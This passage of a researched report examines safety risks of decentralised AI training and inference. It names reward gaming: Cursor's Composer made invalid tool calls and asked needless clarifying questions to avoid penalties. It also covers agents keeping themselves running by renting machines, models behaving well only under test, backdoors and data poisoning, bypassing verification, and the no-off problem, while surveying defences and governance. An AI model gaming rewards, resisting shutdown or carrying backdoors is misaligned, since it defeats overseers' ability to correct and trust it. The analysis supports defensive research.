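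Composer's gains were smaller. Compared with the existing version, the share of its edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor didn't publish error ranges, and no outside group has repeated the test. So far, feedback from a very large number of users has produced useful but modest gains. The advantage could become decisive if such gains keep adding up, but these results don't show how long the gains last.

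Supporters of distributed systems can also reply that some of the best feedback never reaches the largest service. A hospital or law firm may refuse to send its records to an AI company but be willing to train a model on its own machines. A hundred corrections from one team may also teach a model that team's habits better than a million from strangers. But central owners can adapt models to their customers too. Cursor is looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations, and a customer who trusts the company with its code would get a model adapted to its work without owning any hardware.

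Federated learning would let many such groups pool what they learn without sharing their records. Fifty hospitals could merge adapters every night, with each spending well under a minute on transfers. Privacy would be incomplete because an update can reveal something about the data used to produce it. The hospitals would also have to agree on what counts as a good answer, and they would have much less feedback in total than Cursor. This reply is therefore strongest in fields where records are private and users have similar needs, and weak for a general chatbot.

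Open weights could let a company with users but no base model of its own enter the market. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* notes that Cursor built Composer on an open-source model and then specialised it using real work in its editor. But a company can also improve a freely released model this way and never return the improvements to the people who share the original.

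### Why safety tests expire

A safety test normally applies to the model that people go on to use, but with online learning that model may have been replaced by the time the test ends. If Cursor released a version every five hours without a break, a two-week outside test would end 67 versions later. Cursor runs its own tests before each release, but a quick automatic check can't replace weeks of work by specialists looking for dangerous abilities.

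The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the risk with an imaginary coding assistant. Security researchers discuss software weaknesses with it, and over six months it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object, often with good reason, when it refuses a request, and training on their satisfaction makes it refuse less often. Both of the original test results become wrong even though nobody attacks the system. Because the example is invented, it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

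Online learning can weaken a model's refusals because safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so catastrophic forgetting can affect it like an old language or skill. An adapter, or Google's method of adding new weights, would leave the original weights unchanged, so the tested version could be restored. But the added weights still change the model's answers while they are in use, and they may override the original safety training.

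Rewards based on people's reactions can also reinforce unwanted behaviour. Cursor's training data originally excluded cases where Composer made an invalid call to another program. On a task where Composer would probably fail, a real attempt had a negative expected reward and an invalid call avoided the penalty, so training favoured invalid calls. Composer also asked more and more clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

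Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are harder to miss in real use than in a simulation, because real users complain. This is convincing for faults that annoy the user, but much less so for answers that please the user and harm somebody else, such as working instructions for an attack, because those get only positive feedback.

Users could exploit this deliberately. If a service has ten million users, the ratings of a thousand would hardly affect its general behaviour. But if only 500 other people ask about some obscure and dangerous subject, the thousand would supply two thirds of the feedback on it. Participants in a merged model could do the same thing more directly, because they send updates instead of ratings. Ordinary training runs also face corrupted updates, but only until training ends.

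Private copies avoid this manipulation, since nobody else can change them. They create a different problem, because there may eventually be as many models as users. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes a model discriminate against clients. The original developer had prevented such discrimination, another company had adapted the model for insurers, and the agent didn't intend the change. It is hard to say which of the three should be liable, and the agent probably knows the least about how to detect the problem.

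Training compute also keeps growing after release. Suppose that Covenant-72B learned from a billion tokens every five hours. Each cycle would take about 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the model's total training compute would double after 1,100 cycles, or seven and a half months. Laws that use training-compute thresholds would need a rule on whether these later cycles count. With private copies, it is even less clear what to count, since 10,000 owners could together do a great deal of training without any single model receiving much of it.

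### Which remedies work without a central operator

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested version, logging what it has learned, and re-testing it automatically when it has changed too much. A central owner could do all three, because there is only one current version and the owner can withhold the next. Regulators would still need continuing access to check that the owner did so.

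Drift limits are harder to design than they sound. A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, so it makes more sense to compare answers. One standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for each possible result multiplies the new probability by ln(new/old) and adds these up. If a model used to refuse a dangerous request 99 per cent of the time and now refuses 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is

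0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0.14

A tenfold increase in dangerous answers is easy to detect when looking only at dangerous requests. But if only 10 of 10,000 test requests are dangerous and the rest get the same answers as before, the average is 0.00014, and a limit on that average would miss the increase. A useful limit has to apply to dangerous requests separately.

Drift limits also slow learning. INTELLECT-2's training used a KL divergence penalty to limit drift. In smaller trials, Jaghouar and colleagues found that a stronger penalty delayed the collapse of an unstable model but made it learn more slowly. Users who want a model that adapts quickly would have a reason to loosen the limit.

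The owner of a private copy can turn off any of these protections, and anyone can already remove the refusals from an open-weight model by retraining it. The protections could therefore only help owners against accidental changes, which is still worthwhile. Software could test the model every night, keep the last good adapter, and return to it after a failed test. The insurance agent might well choose a product that did this, especially if a record of passed tests reduced their liability.

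A shared model gives participants more evidence for tracing a problem, because they already exchange updates and each of them can log who sent what. Saving an 80-megabyte merged adapter every day would take only 29 gigabytes a year and allow them to reconstruct every version. However, the log doesn't include the conversations behind an update, and publishing them would destroy the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. An investigator could find the update that caused a problem but might not learn why it did.

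Participants can also check that they are all running the version that passed the tests. In INTELLECT-2, each node calculated a checksum of its copy, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and compared it with the one published by the training machines. A network without a central operator could do the same if several independent testers signed the checksum of each version they approved.

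Re-testing is harder to share. If everyone can see the test questions, participants can train their updates to pass them, so the testers have to keep at least some questions secret. They also have to keep the tests out of the feedback, or the model may learn to behave well only when a conversation looks like a test. Participants who prefer a rejected version can still run it, because they already have its weights. A design like Long and colleagues' unextractable weights could change this, since a version would disappear if enough nodes stopped running it. However, outside testers could then examine the model only with the network's cooperation.

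Merging less often would make testing easier. If a network merged once a week, its testers would have seven days with each version, and its members could exchange all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in little more than an hour. But the network would learn from its users much more slowly than Cursor does, and any dangerous fault the testers missed could stay in use for a week.

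## Safety risks of distributed inference

Even a model whose weights never change can be risky to run on other people's machines. A machine's owner may read the requests it receives or return false answers. If no company runs the service, nobody may be able to prevent misuse of the model or switch it off. Some of these risks already exist when someone runs a downloaded open-weight model at home, so only the additional risks can be attributed to distributed inference.

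### Who can read a request

A machine needs the text of a request to answer it, so the machine's owner can copy the text. Encrypting the connection protects the request only in transit. Lin and Zhang acknowledge this risk in their design for the Open Inference Market, where a gateway sends requests to graphics card owners. If 1 per cent of the machines kept copies and the gateway chose machines at random, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one copied.

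Splitting a model between machines doesn't hide the text, although each node receives only lists of numbers. In the earlier Llama 2 70B example, the user's computer looks up each token in a table and sends the matching 8,192 numbers to the first node. The table is part of the public weights, so the first node can use it to turn the numbers back into the token. Recovery is harder for later nodes because their numbers have already been through several layers. But anyone with the weights can guess the text, calculate the numbers it would produce and compare them with those received. If all four nodes could recover the text, rather than only the first, the chance that at least one of them copies it would rise from 1 per cent to almost 4 per cent.

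Lin and Zhang's main protection is to sort requests by sensitivity:

- Public requests go to outside machines, but only if the sender has explicitly agreed.
- Sensitive requests stay on machines that the sender trusts or that the operator runs.
- Confidential requests could go to outside machines with trusted hardware, once that technology is mature enough.

Sorting requests by sensitivity works only if people judge their own requests correctly, and a routine programming question may contain a password. Sorting also sends the most private work back to the operator's machines, which limits how much work the network can share. Checking answers also exposes requests, because an auditor needs the original request to rerun it. The service therefore keeps some requests until the payment delay is over.

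Trusted hardware would let a stranger's machine process a request that its owner can't read. The chip runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the rest of the machine can't inspect. The user's computer checks this area from a distance, a procedure known as remote attestation:

1. The chip calculates a checksum of the software in the sealed area.
2. It signs the checksum with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
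3. The user's computer checks the signature and compares the checksum with that of the approved software.
4. If both are correct, it encrypts the request so that only the sealed area can read it.

This protection isn't yet practical for most home participants. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to govern models in use, estimates that commercial inference services could offer it within two or three years. Nvidia's H100 and B200 data-centre chips support it, but none of the four large services in the review offered it through its standard API. Users would also have to trust the manufacturer to keep its keys secret.

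Some cheaper designs put only part of the model in the sealed area and send disguised numbers to an ordinary graphics card for the heavy computing. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports successful attacks on designs that prepare their disguises in advance and reuse them. In a much simplified version, if the sealed area hides two numbers by adding the same secret to both, subtracting one result from the other cancels the secret and reveals the difference between the original numbers. The attacks didn't break into the sealed area, so they don't show that running the whole model inside it is unsafe. However, the paper didn't examine whether the chip itself could leak secrets.

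The privacy risk comes from using other people's machines. Open weights offer the best protection, because users can run a model on their own computers without sending the text anywhere. Commercial services can read requests too. Ansari notes that OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse, and that Google's standard period is 90 days. But their customers know which company has the text and can hold it to a contract, which is much harder with an anonymous graphics card owner.

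### Whether the answer comes from the right model

A paid participant can save money by running a smaller model than the customer ordered, or by storing the ordered model's weights in fewer bits. They could also add hidden instructions, for example to recommend a certain product.

Customers have reason to worry that they aren't getting the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of well-known models, whose customers often live in countries where the official services aren't available. They found 17 resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three resellers by sending chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations failed to match the model on sale. At two resellers, "GPT-5" looked more like GLM-4-9B,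 a small open-weight model.

The test is fairly reliable. It wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases on servers the team set up itself, a rate that would produce less than one false alarm in 24 tests. But a match with another model doesn't prove that the reseller used that model. Four of the eleven failures also don't look like attempts to save money, because the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one on sale. The test also missed at least one serious problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the correct model at all three resellers, yet its score on medical exam questions fell from 84 per cent on the official service to about 37 per cent.

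In everyday use, a customer might not notice that a cheaper model has been substituted for the one they requested. One reseller's version of GPT-4o mini seemed to be Qwen2.5-7B. The two real models score almost the same on difficult science questions, 45 and 43 per cent, but 14 and 3 per cent on competition mathematics.

None of these resellers was a peer-to-peer network, so the study doesn't estimate how often graphics card owners would cheat. It does suggest that customers who can't check a seller's work can receive the wrong model even when inference isn't distributed.

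### Fingerprints from inside the model

Open weights make checking easier, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the same model again. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, describe a method that compares numbers from inside the model as well as the text:

1. After every 32 tokens, the participant's software looks at the hidden state in the last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
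2. It records the 128 largest numbers and their positions. It stores them as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 2 bytes per point instead of 6. The whole fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full hidden states of all 32 tokens.
3. A checker runs the finished text through the same model and compares the results with the fingerprint.

The two sets of numbers rarely match exactly, because different graphics cards round their results differently. Rounding affects large numbers less, so TOPLOC uses those. Computers store each number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two, and the checker counts how many of the 128 numbers have a different power in the two sets. It rejects the result if more than 38 do, and it also applies stricter tests for smaller differences.

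In the team's experiments, honest work on different cards and software produced at most 28 such differences. Hidden instructions produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125, so the method made no mistakes. Checking is also fast, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. Jaghouar and colleagues, who used TOPLOC in the INTELLECT-2 run, say checking can be up to 100 times faster than producing the text.

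Ong and colleagues admit that a participant could let a small model write the answer and use the large one only to produce the TOPLOC fingerprint. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked how the nodes had chosen their tokens. Small changes to the instructions or the weights are also hard to detect. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes changes to several layers that can together alter the answer while the last layer still passes the check. That paper proposes a rival method, but its criticism is plausible because TOPLOC checks only one layer.

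A cryptographic proof could show that a participant had carried out the whole computation correctly, but producing one is currently far too slow. Ong and colleagues calculate that one method, zkLLM, would need about 23 days to produce the proof for a single 2,000-token answer from Llama 2 13B.

All these checks also require a record of the exact weights, which takes more work if the model keeps learning while people use it.

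### Making cheating unprofitable

A network doesn't have to check every answer if cheaters expect to lose more than they gain. The Open Inference Market delays each payment, and a card owner caught cheating loses all pending payments.

Suppose a worker earns r per job, does n jobs a day and waits W days for each payment. The network then holds n × W × r of the worker's money. Cheating on one job saves at most r, because honest work would lose money if its costs were higher than the payment. If auditors re-run a fraction p of the jobs and recognise a cheat with probability d, cheating doesn't pay when

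p × d × n × W × r ≥ r

Dividing both sides by d × W × r gives

p × n ≥ 1 / (d × W)

The left side is the number of checks per worker per day. With 90 per cent detection and a seven-day delay, it has to be at least 1 / (0.9 × 7) = 0.16. Lin and Zhang double this for safety, which gives about 0.32 checks a day, or one every three days.

The number of jobs doesn't appear on the right side because a busier worker has more money at stake. Someone who does 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments waiting, so checking one job in 6,300 is enough. The worker must not know before answering which jobs will be checked, so the network chooses them with a random number that it publishes only after the worker has delivered the answer.

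New workers have no payments waiting, so auditors check their first job and then gradually check less often. A worker who does 2,000 jobs a day goes through about 21 checks before a full week's payments have built up, and also needs a deposit of about a ninth of one payment. A cheat who returns under a new name has to repeat the process.

False accusations can make the system unworkable. An honest worker who is wrongly accused loses a week's income, so the average share of income lost this way is

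checks per day × rate of false accusations × W

At the minimum of 0.16 checks a day, auditors could wrongly flag at most 0.9 per cent of honest jobs before honest workers lost more than 1 per cent of their income on average. At 0.32 checks a day, the limit falls to 0.45 per cent. A longer payment delay doesn't help, because it allows fewer checks but makes each false accusation more expensive. In general, if cheating saves a full payment, Lin and Zhang require that the false-accusation rate divided by the detection rate not exceed the share of income that honest workers will accept losing.

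It isn't clear whether a network of mixed home machines could meet this limit. Lin and Zhang sent 16 of their BeeNet test requests with settings that remove random variation, and each of the two models gave word-for-word identical answers. But the hardware label was always the same, and 16 requests are far too few to measure an error rate below 1 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that workers are rational and care only about money, that auditors are honest and reach their verdicts before payment, and that the payments have real value. The weakest assumption is that a cheat gains only the money saved by not doing the computing. A false answer could be worth 1,000 times the payment if it led a program to send money to the wrong account, for example. The network would then need about 317 checks a day, or 16 per cent of jobs for a worker who does 2,000 a day.

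The model does not cover saboteurs who want to cause harm and don't care about being paid. If one job in 6,300 is checked and a check detects 90 per cent of false answers, a single false answer has about a one in 7,000 chance of being caught. A saboteur could falsify 700 answers and still have about a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. For important requests, users could send the same request to several machines with different owners and compare the answers, but this would multiply the cost.

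### Misuse without a provider

A company that serves a model can refuse dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Ansari's review shows how much oversight depends on such a company. It covers six ways to monitor the use of models, seven ways to verify what a service is doing and seven ways to enforce rules. Fifteen of the twenty already have some working commercial technology behind them, but how well they work depends on who is trying to get around them:

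| Who is trying to get around the controls | Adequate controls, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A user with few resources | 13 |
| A user with moderate resources | 6 |
| A user with the resources of a state | 3 |
| A state that runs the model itself | 0 |

The last row is zero largely because whoever runs the model also controls its logs, filters and limits. A person with an open-weight model at home has the same control, though over a smaller model and with far fewer resources. Ansari doesn't rate home use separately, but notes that it leaves no shared system for monitoring.

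A peer-to-peer network can keep more of these controls than a home machine if it has a gateway like the one in Lin and Zhang's design:

| Control | Commercial provider | Network with a gateway | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying users and closing accounts | Available | Possible if the gateway requires accounts | None |
| Filtering requests and answers | Available | Possible at the gateway | The user can switch it off |
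| Keeping records for investigators | Available | Possible at the gateway | None, unless the user keeps them |
| Testing the model before release | By the developer | By the developer | By the developer |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Present | Present if workers use the original weights | The user can remove them by retraining |

Whether anyone can screen requests depends much more on who controls access than on where the chips are. A gateway that receives every request could apply the same rules as a large company, even if all the graphics cards were in people's homes. In a network without a gateway, such as WWW.Serve, each machine's owner would have to decide which requests to accept, and a refused user could try another machine.

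Ansari makes a similar distinction for models retrained to be harmful. A separate filter or a limit on each account can still work if whoever retrained the model doesn't control the service.

Screening requests conflicts with protecting users' privacy. If trusted hardware hides a request from the card's owner, the owner can't tell whether it is dangerous. A gateway could inspect requests before encrypting them, but it would then be able to read everyone's text. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of private communications and thinks the law on such monitoring is still underdeveloped.

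Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised AI by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do. A network adds little risk for a model that fits on one graphics card, since a malicious user can run the model at home and leave fewer traces. For larger models, a network could help malicious users who can't afford the hardware. At the 3.8 tokens per second of the earlier example, one user would need about three days to generate a million tokens. This makes a split model a poor tool for mass-producing scams, but an attacker who needed only one good answer could easily wait.

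Such a person could also rent data-centre chips. Kryś and colleagues say work on identity checks for cloud customers is moving too slowly. Most of the risk of misuse without a provider therefore comes from open weights, and distributed inference increases that risk mainly for models too large to run at home.

Where there is no provider, Ansari would fall back to controls on the chips, which would be difficult for the many gaming cards that people already own. Kryś and colleagues also support research on making society more resilient, which could include fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers find them.

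### Switching a model off

A few people can shut down a model that runs only in one company's data centres. Long uses the term "no-off problem" for the loss of this ability when many people run or train a model together.

Open-weight models already have a version of this problem. Each downloaded copy works independently, so closing one has no effect on the others.

A model split between machines is easier to stop than one copied whole onto each machine, because it needs at least one working machine for every stage. If a model had ten stages, with ten machines for each, and a government closed half of the 100 machines at random, there would still be about a 99 per cent chance that every stage had a working machine. If it closed 90 at random, the chance would fall to about 0.06 per cent, because the remaining ten would have to include one for each stage. If each of the 100 machines held a complete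 copy instead, closing 90 would leave ten copies running.

If the split model's weights were public, someone could download the missing stage and restart the model. If the network had kept the weights unextractable and nobody had saved that stage, the model might be lost permanently.

Joint training runs are harder to stop because participants may have a strong reason to continue. Long points out that those who leave would give up their share of a potentially valuable model. For a run to stop, enough people would have to withdraw at about the same time, and newcomers would have to turn down the chance to replace them. In his most serious scenario, the model becomes able to influence people and persuades them to contribute more machines.

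If a network checks work only occasionally, outsiders could stop a dangerous run by joining and deliberately contributing bad work, though this would be expensive. Better checks would protect against saboteurs but also make a dangerous run harder to stop. Near-perfect checks would rule out this method and might leave only physical measures, such as cutting network connections.

Existing networks still have people who can switch them off. Pluralis kept the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B on its own machines, so it could have stopped the training run by turning them off. The Open Inference Market would also start with a single operator. Lin and Zhang plan for the operator to gradually give up control over the machines, the records, the checking of work and the release of payments. The network could then continue without any particular operator. This would protect users from losing access,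 but would also remove the easiest way to shut down a dangerous model.

Large-scale use of AI models has also depended on data centres that governments can identify, so governments can intervene even after a developer has released a model's weights. Closing those data centres would greatly reduce use of the model, though it would not stop every copy. A fully peer-to-peer network could remove this option if it grew large enough, and Kryś and colleagues know of no clear solution.

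Long accepts that the no-off problem is the most serious long-term risk of Protocol Learning, his proposal for jointly owned models. But he believes that the proposal would lower the overall risk from AI, for three main reasons:

- **Openness.** Everyone would know how the model was designed and what data it learned from, so nobody could secretly build in harmful behaviour.
- **Less competition.** Companies would have less reason to race each other if the largest models required cooperation.
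- **Shared control.** Nobody could retrain the model for harmful purposes without the agreement of many other participants.

Openness would help investigators, but Long goes too far when he says it would remove the whole risk of hidden harmful behaviour, because people can't reliably predict what a model will do from its design and training data. The argument about competition assumes that networks can outgrow the largest companies, which Epoch AI doesn't expect this decade. Shared control would be a real advantage over open weights, but it depends on a method for protecting weights that researchers have tested only in simulations. Shared control also wouldn't make existing open-weight models safer. Long's conclusion may be right, but he doesn't estimate how the benefits compare with the danger of being unable to stop a model.

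An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, might try to keep itself running by renting machines. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models' ability to copy themselves, using a set of tests called RepliBench. The best models could start machines at cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running. However, the tests covered separate steps in controlled conditions, and the models are now old.

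The identity checks could be less of an obstacle on a peer-to-peer network. Participants in the Open Inference Market identify themselves with a cryptographic key, and anyone can create as many keys as they like. Cost might not be much of an obstacle either, since generating 100 output tokens per second around the clock would cost about 70 cents a day at BeeNet's published price.

But in a network that sells answers rather than renting out machines, the workers run models they have chosen to offer and send back text. An agent based on one of those models could buy the computing for its next steps, but it would still need another computer for its tools and memory, and shutting down that computer would stop it. An agent based on a closed model would first have to steal its own weights and then find owners of large enough machines who were willing to load them.

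## Safety risks of distributed training

A faulty or malicious machine in a distributed training run can change the model that everyone later uses, whereas in a shared inference network it spoils only the answers it produces. Training spread across many places may also be harder for governments to notice, and if nobody is clearly in charge, there may be no one who is required to test the model or pay for the harm it causes.

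These risks are larger when many parties train together, especially if strangers can join. When one company trains across its own sites, it controls the machines and a regulator knows whom to question.

### How one bad update reaches every user

In distributed inference, an auditor can rerun a suspicious request and replace a false answer. A bad training update is harder to undo because it goes into the shared weights, which honest nodes then use to start their next round of training. Everyone who downloads the finished model gets the result. The organisers can return to an earlier saved version only if they discover the problem, and they lose all the training done since that version was saved.

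Simple averaging gives little protection against a bad update. Suppose 19 honest nodes each send a change of 0.01 for a weight and a twentieth node sends 10. The average is (19 × 0.01 + 10) / 20 ≈ 0.51, about fifty times the change the honest nodes sent.

Sabotage this crude makes the model visibly worse, but a backdoor is much harder to notice. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

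Companies that own all their machines also risk training on poisoned data, because they use text from the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of poisoned documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

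Joint training gives an attacker another way in. Participants send changes to the weights themselves, and the others can't see how they produced them.

### Approved participants and robust averaging

The simplest defence is to admit only approved participants, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1. The organiser then knows who they are and can exclude anyone who misbehaves. But approving participants doesn't verify their updates, and an attacker could break into an honest participant's machine. Restricting admission also keeps out most of the people joint training is supposed to include.

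Robust averaging, such as taking the median, limits the influence of unusual updates. If five nodes propose changes of 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05 and −5 to a weight, the ordinary average is −0.97, but the median is 0.04.

Filtering out unusual updates can discard honest ones and miss malicious ones that look ordinary. A hospital with rare cases, for example, may send updates unlike anyone else's. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, adapted an existing detector of unusual updates to a network whose members were fine-tuning a model together. The detector rejected more than a third of the honest updates and still missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

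Covenant-72B used a simpler protection, which scales each update relative to the median size. In the example with 20 nodes, this would shrink the malicious change from 10 to 0.01, the same size as the others. The attacker's update could still point in the wrong direction, but it would have no more effect than any other node's update.

Robust averaging doesn't protect the messages between nodes in a pipeline, where an early error can grow and make honest nodes further along appear to be at fault. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts trusted checking machines between the stages. Each checker keeps a running average of the numbers that nodes at one stage normally send, and measures how far each new message is from that average.

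Suppose the normal distances have a median of 1.0, and the middle half lie between 0.8 and 1.2. A common statistical rule flags any distance that differs from the median by more than 1.5 times the width of that middle range, here 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. SENTINEL adjusts the 1.5 multiplier during training to keep false alarms rare. It bans a node after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is extreme.

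The Pluralis team tested SENTINEL on models of up to 4 billion parameters with up to 176 nodes. It caught strong attacks reliably, and the attacks it missed did little damage to the training loss. However, the tests covered only attempts to disrupt training, not backdoors. SENTINEL also needs trusted operators to run its checkers and the nodes in the first and last stages.

### How Gauntlet scores updates

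Covenant-72B let strangers join, so its organisers needed a way to judge their work. They used Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had first tried on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In each round, a validator does the following:

1. It checks that updates arrived on time and in the right format, and that the senders' copies of the model are up to date.
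2. It picks some of the participants at random and applies each one's update separately to a copy of the model. It then measures how much the update reduces the average prediction error on a small sample of text.
3. It compares the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Someone who really trained on the assigned text should do better on it, while someone who copied another participant's update usually won't.
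4. It combines the results with those from earlier rounds in a ranking, because a single score is noisy.
5. It selects the highest-ranked participants, and everyone averages their updates.

The score in step 2 is

score = loss before the update − loss after the update

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002, and if it rises to 2.510, the score is −0.010. The validator doesn't repeat the participant's training, so participants can use better methods or more data than the organisers asked for.

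The validator can't fully test every update. In the run with 1.2 billion parameters, it scored five participants per round, while the 15 highest-ranked contributed updates. If 20 participants had been active, it would have fully tested each one about once every four rounds. In 2025, Lidin and colleagues acknowledged that a participant could do damage with a single bad update before losing rank, and that Gauntlet might not detect some malicious participants.

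The validator also has a lot of power. In that earlier run, the validator with the most money at stake supplied the list of selected participants. Gauntlet lets people contribute without trusting one another, but they still have to trust the validator that scores them.

### Whether a backdoor could pass the loss test

An update containing a backdoor could probably pass a check that scores updates by average loss. Suppose the trigger appears in one test text in a million, and the backdoor raises the loss on that text by 5. The average rises by only 0.000005, which is far too little to notice. A small sample of the test texts would almost certainly not contain the trigger. If the rest of the update was useful, the attacker might get a good score.

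In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) showed that loss measurements can fail to reveal a backdoor. In their experiment, several nodes fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters together, and an attacker controlled a quarter of its layers. The loss on separate test text barely changed, but when a harmful request included the trigger, the share of safe responses fell from 80 to 6 per cent. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60 per cent of harmful requests.

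This was a small model without Gauntlet's defences, so the result doesn't show that the same backdoor would have survived in Covenant-72B. Averaging with many honest updates might have weakened it. Lidin and colleagues simulated only a participant with twice the usual amount of data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, not a backdoor attack. Covenant-72B's benchmark scores are good evidence that nobody wrecked the training run, but benchmark questions are unlikely to contain an attacker's secret trigger.

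A better defence is to test how a model behaves after each update. Biswas and colleagues tried this with 16 nodes that exchanged adapters with their neighbours. One node planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger. Without a defence, the backdoor worked 48 to 63 per cent of the time on average in the attacker's neighbours, which had not trained on the harmful examples. In the worst-affected honest node, it worked up to 78 per cent of the time.

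In a defence called CHORUS, each node shows a neighbour's adapter an example of a refusal and measures how readily the adapter copies it. Adapters with a refusal backdoor copy refusals much more readily than clean ones. The nodes that received the same adapter share their scores and vote on whether to reject it. They also collect the adapter's refusals and check whether it seems to have memorised one.

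In the main experiment, one test alone missed 10 per cent of the attacker's updates and the other missed 8 per cent, but together they missed none. CHORUS reduced the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2 per cent and rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest adapters.

These results are encouraging, but CHORUS tests for only one known kind of behaviour, so a backdoor that made a model write insecure code would need a different test. CHORUS also assumes that most of each node's neighbours are honest, and it has to query every adapter, which would take far more resources with full updates to a 72-billion-parameter model. Research on such defences is still early. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes another defence, describes the effect of backdoors on joint fine-tuning as underexplored.

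### Why regulators look for large sites

Governments have relied on large data centres to find the most powerful training runs because these sites are easy to detect and have few owners, as Kryś and colleagues note, citing Sastry and colleagues (2024). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can restrict access to advanced chips and that FLOP are measurable and roughly indicate a model's abilities. Data and training methods are much easier to copy and hide than chips.

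The main AI safety laws use training-compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires its provider to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, and allows penalties of up to $1 million.

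Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives figures for several models that help to put these thresholds in perspective:

| Training FLOP | Rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU criterion for a general-purpose model |
| 4.8 × 10²³ | Covenant-72B |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold for systemic risk |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) |
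| 10²⁶ | SB 53 threshold |

Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach the EU threshold for systemic risk. If the compute used in joint training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, as it did between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, a run could reach that threshold in early 2028 and California's in mid-2029. These dates are rough, but close enough for legislators to start planning.

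Thresholds also depend on developers reporting accurate figures, and Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check those figures.

When a company openly trains across several sites, regulators can add up the compute at all of them. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train the leading models. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute. Transformer warns that reinforcement learning could make oversight harder, because it needs less communication between sites.

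Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concluded in May 2026 that a developer determined to hide its training could exceed all the current thresholds by splitting the work across small sites, though at extra cost. His conclusion comes from a simulation that extrapolates far beyond published experiments, so it is a reason to prepare but not evidence that anyone has done this.

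Open joint runs are usually easy to find because they have to recruit participants. Regulators could learn Covenant-72B's size from its published paper. It is harder to decide whom to regulate and to know whether anyone could stop a run if its participants wanted to continue.

### Registries, whistleblowers, inspections and export controls

Rahman rates several remedies by how well they would work against private groups and against governments. Ansari rates how soon the hardware measures could be ready:

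| Remedy | Against private groups (Rahman) | Against governments (Rahman) | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Near-term |
| Whistleblower schemes | High | Low | Not rated |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Available now |
| Export controls | Not rated | Not rated | Available now |

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal. This is practical partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. A registry could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. But many existing chips can't take part in such checks, and they will remain useful for years. Registration could burden ordinary owners, depending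 on which chips it covers.

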